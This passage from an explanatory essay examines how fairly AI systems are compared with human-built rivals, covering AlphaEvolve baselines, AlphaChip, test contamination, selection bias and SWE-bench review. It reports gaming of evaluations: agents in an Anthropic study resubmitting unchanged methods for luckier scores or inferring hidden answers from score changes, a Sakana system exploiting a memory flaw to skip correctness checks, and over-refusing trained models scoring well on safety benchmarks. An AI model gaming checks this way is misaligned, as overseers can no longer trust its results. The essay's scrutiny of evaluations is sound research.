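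The gain on tables is real. The search made the published algorithm faster by storing counts instead of recomputing them and by replacing slow library functions, changes that engineers routinely make when speed matters. An AI that can make them for less than $7 is very useful, but the result is weak evidence that it can find designs that a human team could not.

### Twenty dollars of sampling

If an AI search beats a human design, the search procedure may not be the reason. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests this on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. It compares two much simpler methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from Sakana AI, because Google hasn't released AlphaEvolve.

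The simpler method, random sampling, has a model write many separate programs and keeps the best. The other, sequential sampling, generates 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran successfully and shows them to the model before it writes the next 20. After ten rounds it starts again. Favouring high-scoring parents is the central idea of code evolution, and neither method does this.

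Each method had $20 per problem and a prompt with little expert knowledge. Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and random sampling did so on four. ShinkaEvolve was reasonably well tuned. Risi works at Sakana AI, and one of ShinkaEvolve's developers helped with the runs. Gideoni and colleagues also adjusted its settings after the defaults proved uncompetitive, but they could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so luck may have affected individual results.

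The table shows five of the problems. Lower is better for the uncertainty inequality, and higher is better for the others.

| Problem | Best before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve, $20 | Sequential sampling, $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles in a square | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.63590 |
| Placing 11 points to avoid small triangles | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0365 |
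| Uncertainty inequality | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.14465 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1178 |
| Kissing problem in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 |

Sequential sampling equalled or beat AlphaEvolve on four of the nine problems, but this doesn't show that simple methods can replace AlphaEvolve. On the kissing problem, sequential sampling reached only 438 spheres, far below both AlphaEvolve's 593 and the 592 that people had already found. It improved on the earlier record in four of the nine problems, while AlphaEvolve did so in all nine.

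AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown, though Gideoni and colleagues think it was probably much higher than $20. Without results at a range of budgets, nobody can say how much of its lead came from the search method and how much from extra spending. Their paper gives good evidence that sophisticated search adds little at $20, but it doesn't show whether that holds at much larger budgets, such as $20,000.

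### When an expert changes the problem

Gideoni and colleagues found a much larger gain by changing what the programs searched through. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. The function is never negative beyond some distance from the origin, and its transform is never negative beyond some other distance. The aim is to find a function that minimizes the product of the two distances.

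Nobody can search all functions, so in 2017 Gonçalves and colleagues considered only those they could build from four particular polynomials. Numerical optimisation gave them a bound of 0.3523. AlphaEvolve searched the same family and reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight polynomials and rescaled them to prevent numerical errors. With these changes, ShinkaEvolve, random sampling and sequential sampling all reached 0.3482 within the same $20 budget.

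The change of formulation therefore improved the bound by 0.0039, about twenty times as much as AlphaEvolve had. After that change, the choice of search method made little difference. The researchers chose this problem, one of nine, because they saw a way to improve it, so the result doesn't show how often a better formulation exists.

Smaller amounts of expert knowledge can help too. In the circle problem, a program has to choose both the positions of the circles and their sizes. When Gideoni and colleagues gave the model a function that finds the best sizes for any set of positions, random sampling matched ShinkaEvolve's best result. Such knowledge can also hinder a search. ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs that started from a crude program, but in only one of three that started from circles arranged in rings.

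### Automatic designs against a majority vote

Program search can also design scaffolds, but in a study by Gideoni and colleagues the simplest human-made rival did better. Search systems wrote scaffolds for answering questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Each scaffold could call a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, up to ten times per question. The human-made rival asked the same model the question ten times and took the most common answer.

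The systems chose their scaffolds using the 2024 competition, and the researchers then tested those scaffolds on the 2025 competition. Majority voting answered 28.7% of the new questions correctly, compared with 25.7% for ShinkaEvolve's scaffold and 16.0% for one from ADAS, an earlier system. Both systems had judged their candidates on only 30 questions, with three attempts at each, so a scaffold could win by luck. When Gideoni and colleagues added a second round of testing for promising candidates, random sampling found a scaffold that scored 29.0%, about the same as majority voting.

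An evaluator could easily have missed this result by comparing ShinkaEvolve only with ADAS, which would have shown impressive progress in automatic design. Majority voting takes a few lines of code that a competent programmer could write in a few minutes, so leaving it out would have understated what humans can build.

### Google's chip-layout system

The longest-running dispute about an AI's human-built rivals concerns the layout of computer chips. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* in *Nature*. Their system, which Google later named AlphaChip, used reinforcement learning to place a chip's macros. Macros are large components, such as memory blocks, whose positions affect the chip's speed, size and power use. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives rewards for good results.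 They reported that the system produced layouts in less than six hours that were at least as good as those of human engineers, who could need months. Their comparisons included layouts by Google's own engineers and by an academic program called RePlAce.

In an internal paper that became public in 2022, some Google researchers argued that simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, could do better than Google's method. In 2023 Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the parts of the method that Google hadn't released and compared it with simulated annealing, commercial software and human layouts on designs that other researchers could use. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at Synopsys, which sells layout software, reviewed the evidence from both groups and concluded that Google's method did worse than human designers, simulated annealing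 and commercial software.

The critics' main complaint was that Google had tested its system against weak or unavailable rivals. Outsiders couldn't check the human layouts, and the original paper didn't show how the system compared with the best commercial software. The critics also objected that the released version used starting positions from a commercial tool, which they saw as undisclosed help.

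Google replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), by Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean, that the San Diego group hadn't run the method properly. AlphaChip is supposed to learn from earlier chips before it sees a new one, and the group had skipped this stage. The group had also used a twentieth as many experience-gathering processes and half as many graphics processors, and had stopped training too early. Google also objected that the test chips used outdated technology, and said that removing the starting positions had not made its own results worse.

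The San Diego group skipped the earlier learning because Google's published instructions said that training from scratch gave comparable results on a public example. Google's objection still matters, because a poorly run AI system makes a comparison as misleading as a poorly tuned human-built one does. The critics now had to show that they had run the AI system well.

Google has since released code and a pre-trained model, but not the processor designs used in the main comparison or the human layouts that the AI was compared with. Outsiders therefore can't see how good those layouts were or test commercial layout software on the same chips. Google has used AlphaChip in several generations of its processors, which is good evidence that its layouts are useful in practice. But showing whether AlphaChip beats the best alternative would require a test on the chips from the main comparison, with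 each system set up by its own developers and given a similar computing budget.

### Eighty-six of a hundred

In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* reported that Opus 5.5 beat expert programs on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks, compared with 81 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, 67 for GLM-5.3 and 61 for Grok 4.7. Each AI began with a working program and had up to 12 hours to improve it using development data. Hidden test cases then determined the score.

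The hidden cases make the result more convincing. The margins were often large, with Opus 5.5 finishing more than five points ahead of the expert program on 72 tasks. Each system attempted each task only once, so the difference between 86 and 81 could be chance, but chance can't plausibly explain a score of 86 if the AI and the expert programs were equally good.

EconoTimes gives no figure for the effort behind the expert programs, and the meaning of the result depends on it. If a specialist wrote each one in an afternoon, the AI had more time than its rival, as well as a working program to start from. If research groups had refined the programs for years to maximize their score on the same measure, winning 86 times would be strong evidence that AI can surpass the best existing work in this field. Many scientific programs fall between the two, because their developers worked on them for years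 but wanted them to be reliable and easy to understand as well as accurate.

Four different models each beat most of the expert programs, which could mean that all four are very capable or that many of the programs were easy to improve. Evaluators could find out by paying experts to continue from the same starting programs, with the same data and the same 12 hours. At $150 an hour, doing this for 20 of the tasks would cost $36,000. If the experts' new programs still lost most of the time, the objection that the AI had faced untuned rivals would be much weaker.

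### Credit for the search space

In most of these comparisons, people chose the problem, wrote the scorer and designed the search space, which is the range of solutions the AI could consider. When people have designed the search space, it isn't obvious whether the AI, the people or both deserve credit for a win.

People can contribute a lot even after a search has begun. In the Berkeley study, the search for a cheaper way to move data between clouds stopped improving after eight rounds. The researchers then suggested that several destinations could share part of a route, and the score rose by 48%. A search that continued without the suggestion made no further progress. The search on the load-balancing problem had also stalled, and a hint about dividing capacity in proportion to demand raised its score by 28%.

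The 0.3482 bound is a result of people working with AI. The people made the change that mattered most, and three different search methods could do the rest. One could argue that such help shouldn't count against the AI, since human researchers also get their problems from other people and rely on software to do much of the searching. But when Gonçalves and colleagues found the 0.3523 bound with a numerical optimiser, nobody gave the optimiser credit for the discovery.

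Credit is easier to assign when researchers test the AI and the expert's formulation separately. They can run the AI on the original problem without the formulation, and if it does just as well, it deserves most of the credit. Most of the credit belongs to the expert if conventional software, with no language model, does just as well using the formulation. For the uncertainty inequality, Gideoni and colleagues showed that their AI searches needed the new formulation to reach 0.3482, but they didn't report whether an ordinary optimiser could have reached that value with the same formulation.

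The division of work is clearer for the load-balancing program. People identified the problem and made it possible to score an answer by writing the 168-line simulator and deciding how much speed and balance should count. The AI found the zigzag arrangement that made the program so fast, so it is fair to credit the AI with that algorithm, but not with the whole project.

A claim about AI working without people needs cases in which the AI also finds the formulation. Gideoni and colleagues saw no search system do this, but they used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, and newer models may be able to. A direct test would give a current model the 2017 version of the uncertainty inequality, with no hint that a better one exists, and see whether it proposes adding more polynomials. The model must not have already learned the answer from the 2026 paper.

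## Testing on material neither side has tuned against

A model trained on the 2026 paper could propose the extra polynomials from memory and get the same score as if it had derived them. To rule this out, researchers split their material into three sets. The system learns from the training data. Its developers use the validation data to adjust settings, compare versions and decide when to stop. They don't use the held-out data for any of this, so the system's score on it estimates how it will do on new cases.

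People can also tune to a test, as researchers often do with the test cases in their own papers. If only one side of a comparison has had this chance, part of the gap in scores will come from familiarity with the test.

### How a test stops being held out

A test is contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training data. Language models learn from much of the public web, so they may have learned from any benchmark that is online. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI measured the effect by writing over a thousand new problems to match GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, but the strongest models did about equally well on both sets. A possible leak doesn't prove that the first score was wrong, but it is a reason to test again with new questions.

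Simpler statistical models have had the same problem. In *Research Statement*, Kapoor describes checking papers in leading political science journals that claimed complex models could predict civil wars better than logistic regression, a decades-old method. Every claim failed to reproduce because of errors in the evaluation. After those errors were corrected, the complex models did no better than logistic regression. Kapoor later found more than 600 affected papers in over 30 fields.

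Developers can also spoil a test by tuning a system on its test scores, even if they never see the answers. If they keep every change that raises the score and undo every change that lowers it, the system gradually fits those particular questions. In Anthropic's April experiment, some agents even worked out individual hidden answers from changes in their score.

Picking a winner by its test score also tends to overstate how good the winner is. Suppose twenty teams each build a system without looking at the test, and the organiser reports only the highest score. The winner was probably lucky as well as good, so it will tend to do worse on a new test. The more teams there are, the larger the expected drop. New questions solve this problem only if the organiser chooses the winner before scoring it on them.

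### Agents that could iterate and researchers who couldn't

Anthropic's August 2026 comparison of Claude with 28 safety researchers included several tests that the agents hadn't tuned against. Chen and colleagues chose ten alignment failures, which are ways a model's behaviour departs from what its developers want. The failures included deception, helping with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

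For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Once an AI monitor had approved the code, the agent used the method to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five public benchmarks. The agents saw these scores and one another's results, but not the test questions. One more benchmark for each failure stayed hidden, and file permissions kept the agents from reading it.

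A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that the method closed. This is similar to the PGR in Anthropic's April experiment.

The overall score was the geometric mean of these three shares, which is the cube root of their product. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of the three gaps would score 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%. If one benchmark didn't improve, the overall score was zero, so a method couldn't win by fitting a single benchmark.

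The evaluators also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but this check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. For all ten failures, the winning methods lowered the model's score for following instructions.

The 28 researchers had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They submitted 30 written plans for training methods, covering seven failures, and had up to eight hours for each plan. The study's team coded each plan, trained the model from three random starting points and scored the results. The researchers couldn't revise a plan after seeing how it did.

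Both sides' methods were tested on the same benchmarks, but only the agents had tuned against them. Chen and colleagues say this is why they don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They see it as evidence for a division of labour in which agents find promising methods and people refine them.

### The deception scores

The agents' best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people had worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

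In the deception tests, a user pressures a model to say something it has shown it knows is false. The best of the agents' 163 methods closed 82% of the gap. For the six human ideas, the paper marks two leading results, 51% and 68%, and one appears to come from an idea that failed the check on general abilities. The agents led by 14 points if the idea that scored 68% passed the check, and by 31 points if only the one that scored 51% did.

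Anthropic's summary of the study features a much larger gap, 85% against 20%. The first figure averages the agents' best results over several runs, while the second averages all six human ideas. This comparison would favour the agents even if both sides had equally good ideas. The summary also describes Claude's best method as 20% better than the best human proposal, which fits 82% against 68%.

The winning method and the best human idea for deception were both based on training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives without pressure. The human plan described its settings as "starting values to tune", but its author had no chance to tune them. Much of the agents' lead on deception may have come from repeated adjustment rather than a better original idea.

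Chen and colleagues came close to testing this when they started 30 new agent runs from the human ideas. These runs scored about the same as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents evidently didn't need a researcher's idea to start from. But the result also fits the view that most of the score comes from the hours of trial and error after the start. The agents were free to abandon the human ideas, so the experiment can't show what score each idea could have reached.

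### What the hidden tests compared

The study used four kinds of test, and they offer different protection against tuning and selection.

| Test | Did agents tune on its scores? | Did it help choose the method tested? | What was the method compared with? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three to five public benchmarks | Yes | Yes | The untrained model and the human ideas |
| Hidden benchmark | No | Not for the main result | The untrained model |
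| Hidden benchmark on a larger model | No | Yes, through scores on the small model | The larger model without the training |
| Behavioural audit | No | No | The untrained model |

For each failure, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The behavioural audits used a tool called Petri, in which one AI model invented scenarios and talked to the trained model for one, three or five turns, and a judge model scored the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The agents' methods improved the results for almost every failure and conversation length.

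These results are good evidence that the agents found methods that work beyond the benchmarks they tuned on. But they aren't evidence that the agents' methods generalise better than the researchers', because Chen and colleagues report scores for the human ideas only on the public benchmarks, not on the tests that neither side had tuned against.

The human ideas were not audited, so it is unclear whether the agents' lead over them would survive an audit. On deception, the untrained model's audit score was 7.5, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the agents' leaderboard lowered it to 5.4, and the winning method did no better, at 5.7. On prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions planted in material it is reading, the score fell from 8.7 without training to 2.5 with the middle method and 2.1 with the winner. Chen and colleagues ran this check on only two failures, with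 four methods each, so they can't say whether audit scores generally stop improving halfway up the leaderboard. Still, a lead on the public benchmarks may mean little in an audit.

The hidden benchmarks also weren't entirely new. They came from published work that Opus 4.8 might have seen in training and the human researchers might have known. For power seeking and privacy, the hidden test was a separate part of a benchmark that the agents were already tuning on. The audits are a stronger test in this respect, because the auditor invents its scenarios.

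Chen and colleagues also used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to audit and try on larger models. They acknowledge that this made it a validation set for that choice. They then tested the larger models on the same benchmark, so some of the luck that helped a method get chosen could also raise its score with those models. They did not use the audits to choose the methods.

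A further experiment used the audit itself as the target. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 and tested more than 50 solutions. Its best solution used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap on the audit, which is impressive given that the released Opus 4.8 closed 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 had chosen that solution by its audit score, so the 65% is a validation result. A fair comparison with Anthropic's training would need an audit that neither Sonnet 5 nor Anthropic had used.

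### Tuning on one benchmark

To test whether several benchmarks were necessary, Chen and colleagues had one team of agents work on prompt injection with a single benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that the agents hadn't tuned on, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, where the negative figure means the model did worse than before training.

The same method closed 69.4% of the gap on the main study's hidden test benchmark. If the researchers had checked only that benchmark, they would have concluded that the method generalised well. A single hidden benchmark is much better than none, but it can share whatever feature the method exploits.

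They then repeated the experiment on jailbreaks, which are harmful requests in disguise. Each of three teams of eight agents tuned on a different benchmark, and together the teams trained and scored 453 methods. Every team improved on its own benchmark. Each team's winning method changed the average score on the three refusal benchmarks the team hadn't seen by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

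Models could also score higher on two of the benchmarks by refusing more requests of any kind. On one, methods the researchers rejected because they made the model refuse too often closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for acceptable methods. Some trained models answered as few as 6% of harmless requests. An evaluator who looked only at the safety score would have preferred these nearly useless models.

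### The best of 150 scores

Chen and colleagues caution that the agents' figure in their main result is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. The bias can be calculated for a simple case.

Suppose that all the methods are equally good, and that each measured score is the true score plus independent random noise. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let Φ(*z*) be the probability that one score is less than *z*σ above the truth. The probability that all *n* scores are below that level is Φ(*z*)ⁿ. With 150 scores, this equals one half when

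Φ(*z*) = 0.5^(1/150) ≈ 0.9954, which gives *z* ≈ 2.6.

If 150 methods are equally good, the best of their scores has an even chance of being more than 2.6σ too high. On average, it is 2.65σ too high.

The human side had about four ideas per failure, each with three training runs. Averaging three independent scores divides the noise by √3, leaving 0.58σ. The best of four results lies on average 1.03 standard deviations above the truth, so its expected error is 1.03 × 0.58σ, or about 0.6σ. If the agents and the researchers had proposed equally good methods, the agents would still have appeared to lead by about 2σ.

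The agents actually tried between 44 and 221 methods per failure, and people submitted between one and seven ideas. For deception, the agents tried 163 methods and people submitted six ideas, so the expected errors are 2.7σ and 0.7σ, again about 2σ apart. A few of the 163 methods failed the check on general abilities and couldn't win, which reduces the agents' figure slightly.

How much 2σ matters depends on the size of σ. Suppose a method raises the score from 50% to 90% on each of three benchmarks with 200 questions, which is about the study's average. Chance variation in the answers gives each final score a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or 2.1 points. That is 4.2% of the 50-point gap between the starting score and 100%, and averaging the three benchmarks reduces it to about 2.5%. Selection would then add about 5% of the gap to the agents' apparent lead. Differences between training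 runs, which this example leaves out, would increase σ.

Luck alone could explain a 14-point lead on deception only if σ were about seven points, and a 31-point lead only if σ were about 16. The selection effect probably explains only part of the lead.

The simple case also overstates the bias, because real methods differ in quality and the highest score is then more likely to belong to a good one. If the true scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ, the average error of the best of 150 falls to

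2.65σ² / √(σ² + τ²).

When τ is three times σ, this is only 0.84σ. The agents also copied one another's code and faced the same test questions, so their errors weren't fully independent. This reduces the bias further.

Some agents tried to exploit the noise. The study's monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score, which one agent described in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One lucky repeat reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none became a reported winner.

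Evaluators can remove this bias by training the winning method again from several new random starts, scoring it on new questions and reporting the result whatever it is. At 30 minutes of training per run, this would take only a few hours for each failure. Averaging the best scores from several separate searches, as in Anthropic's 85% figure, doesn't remove the bias, because each of those scores was the best of many.

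### Scorers that reward the wrong thing

These calculations treat errors in a score as random. A flawed scorer makes the same error every time, so adding questions doesn't help, and a hidden test with the same flaw will confirm the false result.

Automated search makes such flaws more dangerous because it keeps whatever scores highest. If one program in a thousand exploits a flaw, a search through a thousand programs has a 63% chance of finding at least one such program. If exploiting the flaw raises the score more than any real improvement does, the search will select that program.

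In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an AI system that writes CUDA kernels, small programs that run calculations on Nvidia's graphics processors. The company claimed speeds 10 to 100 times those of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user then examined some of the kernels and found that they had cheated the evaluation. Sakana AI apologised. In its statement, which appears in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company explained that a memory exploit had let the system avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

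The task set was KernelBench, a public benchmark from Stanford. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes several ways to cheat on it. For example, a kernel that does no calculation, and is therefore extremely fast, can pass if the scorer reads its output from memory that still contains the correct answer from an earlier run.

Sakana AI's researchers later measured how much these flaws could distort a result. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that a new system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, but only 1.49 times after the tasks with exploitable flaws were excluded. Some kernels that had passed the checks showed false speedups of 50 to 120 times.

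A 49% gain in speed is useful, and the AI still beat ordinary PyTorch, but the gain is far smaller than the claimed "10 to 100 times". To get more reliable results, Lange and colleagues built a benchmark that tests each kernel on a variety of inputs and starting conditions. Their best speedups on it were about 2.5 times for a model's forward calculations.

False records can also mislead later researchers who use them as a baseline. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used Sakana AI's archive of about 30,000 kernels as a comparison for its own. For each of 59 problems, it took the fastest kernel that the archive listed as correct, checked it for cheating, and moved on to the next fastest if it failed. Without this screening, a new system that didn't cheat could have appeared to lose to programs that skipped the required computation.

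### Blind predictions

The most reliable way to keep competitors from seeing the answers is to use questions whose answers aren't public yet. CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has done this for protein structures every two years since 1994. Laboratories that have determined a protein's three-dimensional shape, or soon will, give the organisers its amino acid sequence before publishing the shape. Competitors predict the shape from the sequence by a deadline, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory results.

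This design protects against all three problems. The answers can't be in the training data, and competitors get no scores to tune on during the contest. A group may submit up to five predictions for a protein, but it has to label one as its first choice in advance, so it can't later pick whichever happens to score best. Competitors know the rules years ahead and can prepare as much as they like, which gives each group a strong incentive to enter its best system.

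In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won by a wide margin, with a median score of 92.4 out of 100. Predictions that score around 90 are roughly as accurate as laboratory measurements. The result convinced many biologists quickly because DeepMind had controlled neither the questions nor the scoring. AlphaFold beat the best prediction methods from other research groups, but people at DeepMind had designed it, so the contest compared human-built systems with one another. The result would bear on the claim that AI can outperform anything a human team could build if an AI had designed the winning system by itself.

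CASP depends on a steady supply of new measurements that outsiders can't look up. Weather, elections and clinical trials also produce results that forecasters can't look up in advance, but no upcoming measurement will reveal the best possible design for an inference engine.

### Sealed problem sets

When new answers aren't available from nature, evaluators can write problems and keep them secret. They run each AI themselves and publish only the scores. They can then give the same problems to people who haven't seen them, so this design is well suited to comparing the two sides.

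Test questions are hard to keep secret when they are used many times. To test a model that runs on its developer's computers, the evaluator has to send it the questions and trust the developer not to keep them. Every published score also helps developers decide which version to release, so after enough rounds the secret set becomes a validation set. Evaluators can slow this down by limiting the number of attempts and replacing the problems regularly.

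Who has access to the problems matters as much as whether they are public. The research group Epoch AI kept most of its FrontierMath problems unpublished, but in January 2025 it acknowledged that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and could see a large share of the problems and solutions. It also kept a separate set that OpenAI hadn't seen. A score on that set is better evidence than a score on the rest, even if OpenAI never trained on the problems it could see.

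### Questions from unpublished papers

CASP and sealed problem sets need answers that someone can check against a standard. Much research has no such standard, because researchers have to decide what would count as an answer and notice when an approach has failed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a team led from Princeton University tried to test this kind of work on clean material, using a design it calls shadow evaluation.

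The team found researchers who had submitted two papers to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. One paper studied the personas that language models adopt, and the other looked for ways to detect when a table of data differs from what a model has learned to expect. These researchers wrote down the main research question of each paper without hinting at a promising approach. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 then had six days, $3,000 for model fees and separate funds for experiments. It could search the whole web because the papers' findings weren't online.

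The original authors reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did the engineering without help. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed problems with their rented processors and proposed initial hypotheses much like the authors' own. But they tested those hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and gave them up too soon. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of trying a new approach. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, had many of the same problems.

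The agents couldn't have remembered the findings, and the team hadn't tuned its scaffold to either question, so the design avoids two problems that affect other tests. The reviewers had spent months on the same questions, so they were unlikely to miss a serious error. The team also asked twelve collaborators beforehand how likely a paper was to earn at least a weak acceptance, and their median estimate was 30%.

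The judging was more open to bias than the questions were. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. They didn't score the human papers alongside the agents', and the human authors had spent far more time and computing on theirs. The Princeton team discloses that some of its core members were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. It also released the reviews and the available records of the runs so that others could check its interpretation.

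The evaluation has only two questions, so it can't give a success rate, and newer models may do better than Opus 4.8. But it gives a concrete reason not to assume that wins on tasks with ready-made scores will carry over to research in general. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team's shorter account, stresses that success in open-ended research is often not immediately clear, so an agent can't simply try variations until its score rises.

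Submitting AI-written papers to a conference under normal review would hide the author's identity, but it would bring back the selection effect. A developer could submit fifty papers and announce only the two acceptances. Reviews are also noisy. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

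Evaluators can also choose problems that nobody has solved, so there is no answer to leak. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gives agents 15 published papers, each with its code, its data, and a direction for further work suggested by one of its authors. But a grading agent judges the results against written rubrics, so a flaw in the rubrics could have the same effect as the flaw in Sakana AI's correctness check. The Princeton design relies on human experts, who are harder to fool but need days for each review.

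In a stronger version of the Princeton evaluation, outside experts would compare each agent's paper with the corresponding human paper before the human paper became public, with the names removed and both texts in a similar style. One of the two human papers has since come out, so its question is no longer a clean test for any model that can search the web or was trained on more recent data.

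## From benchmark results to systems in use

A clean test shows how well a system handles new cases of the kind the test contains. People who depend on a system also need it to handle cases nobody thought to test, and to keep working when its surroundings change. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, contrasts benchmark tasks, which are self-contained and easy to check, with workplace tasks, which often depend on other tasks and other people. A workplace task's goal may shift partway through, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether it was done well.

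### What users need and tests leave out

Benchmarks seldom score the requirements in this table, and any of them can make the system with the lower score the better choice.

| Requirement | How it can reverse a ranking |
|---|---|
| Handling rare inputs | The winner does better on typical cases but fails badly on one case in 10,000, and those failures cost more than it gains elsewhere |
| Reliability | The winner has the higher average but makes unpredictable mistakes, so someone has to check all its work |
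| Fitting other systems | The winner needs data in a form that the company's other software doesn't produce |
| Security | The winner passes every functional test but lets an attacker read customers' records |
| Maintenance | Nobody understands the winner's code well enough to change it when the hardware or the law changes |
| Needs nobody wrote down | The winner shortens the average wait by leaving a few people waiting all day, which no rule had forbidden |

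Maintenance costs could make the inference engine that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote less profitable than SGLang. In the simulation, the new engine earned $3.34 more than SGLang per hour of processor time, or about $29,000 a year for a processor that runs continuously. Other people already maintain SGLang, but a company might need its own engineer to maintain the new engine. At $150 an hour for 2,000 hours a year, that engineer would cost $300,000, so a company with fewer than about ten processors would lose money by switching. A company with a thousand would gain about $29 million a year if the simulated income carried over to real customers.

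### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI reads a problem's description and edits the project's code, and an automatic grader then tests the result. After OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, AI developers widely used it to track progress in programming.

In a real project, a programmer submits a change as a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it into the project's code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench reviewed 296 changes written by AI models, along with 47 human-written ones that the projects had already merged. The maintainers were not told which changes were human-written.

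The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although all of them had already passed a real review. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the models' merge rates were on average 24 points below their test scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

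Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the reported problem. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the number of changes that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60, but the number that the maintainers accepted hardly rose.

The study doesn't show that people write better code than AI under equal conditions, because each model had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a maintainer's comments. METR expects better instructions would fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be smaller for current models. The study found some sign that the gap had been growing over time, but this trend was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only the models that led the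 field at their release.

Automatic tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that the tests in a pull request can be too strict, because programmers write them to check one particular change. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample, where the maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 problems and found a valid change for only one problem. Contamination was a bigger concern, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended a different benchmark for that reason.

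### More code and more software

Two studies from 2026 measured what happens when programmers use AI in their daily work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered developers to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share later reverted (undone) didn't rise. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

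The results differ partly because the two teams measured different stages of the work. A pull request is one proposed change, while a release requires people to decide what to build, review the changes, test them together and fix what breaks. Developers told to produce more may also divide their work into smaller pull requests. The steady revert rate is good evidence that the additional pull requests weren't full of serious errors. But at the same revert rate, twice as many pull requests means twice as many reverted changes for someone to sort out, and code that works but is hard to maintain may never be reverted.

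A simple model shows how a large gain in coding can become a small gain in releases. Suppose writing code takes up a share *f* of the work behind a release, and AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast, which is an increase of 180%. If everything else takes as long as before, the time per release falls to

1 − *f* + *f*/2.8.

For releases to rise by 30%, this has to equal 1/1.3, which gives *f* ≈ 0.36, so on these assumptions coding was just over a third of the work. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, releases would rise by only about 56%. For a larger increase, AI would also have to speed up the other 64%, which coding benchmarks mostly leave out.

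### A compiler for 20,000 dollars

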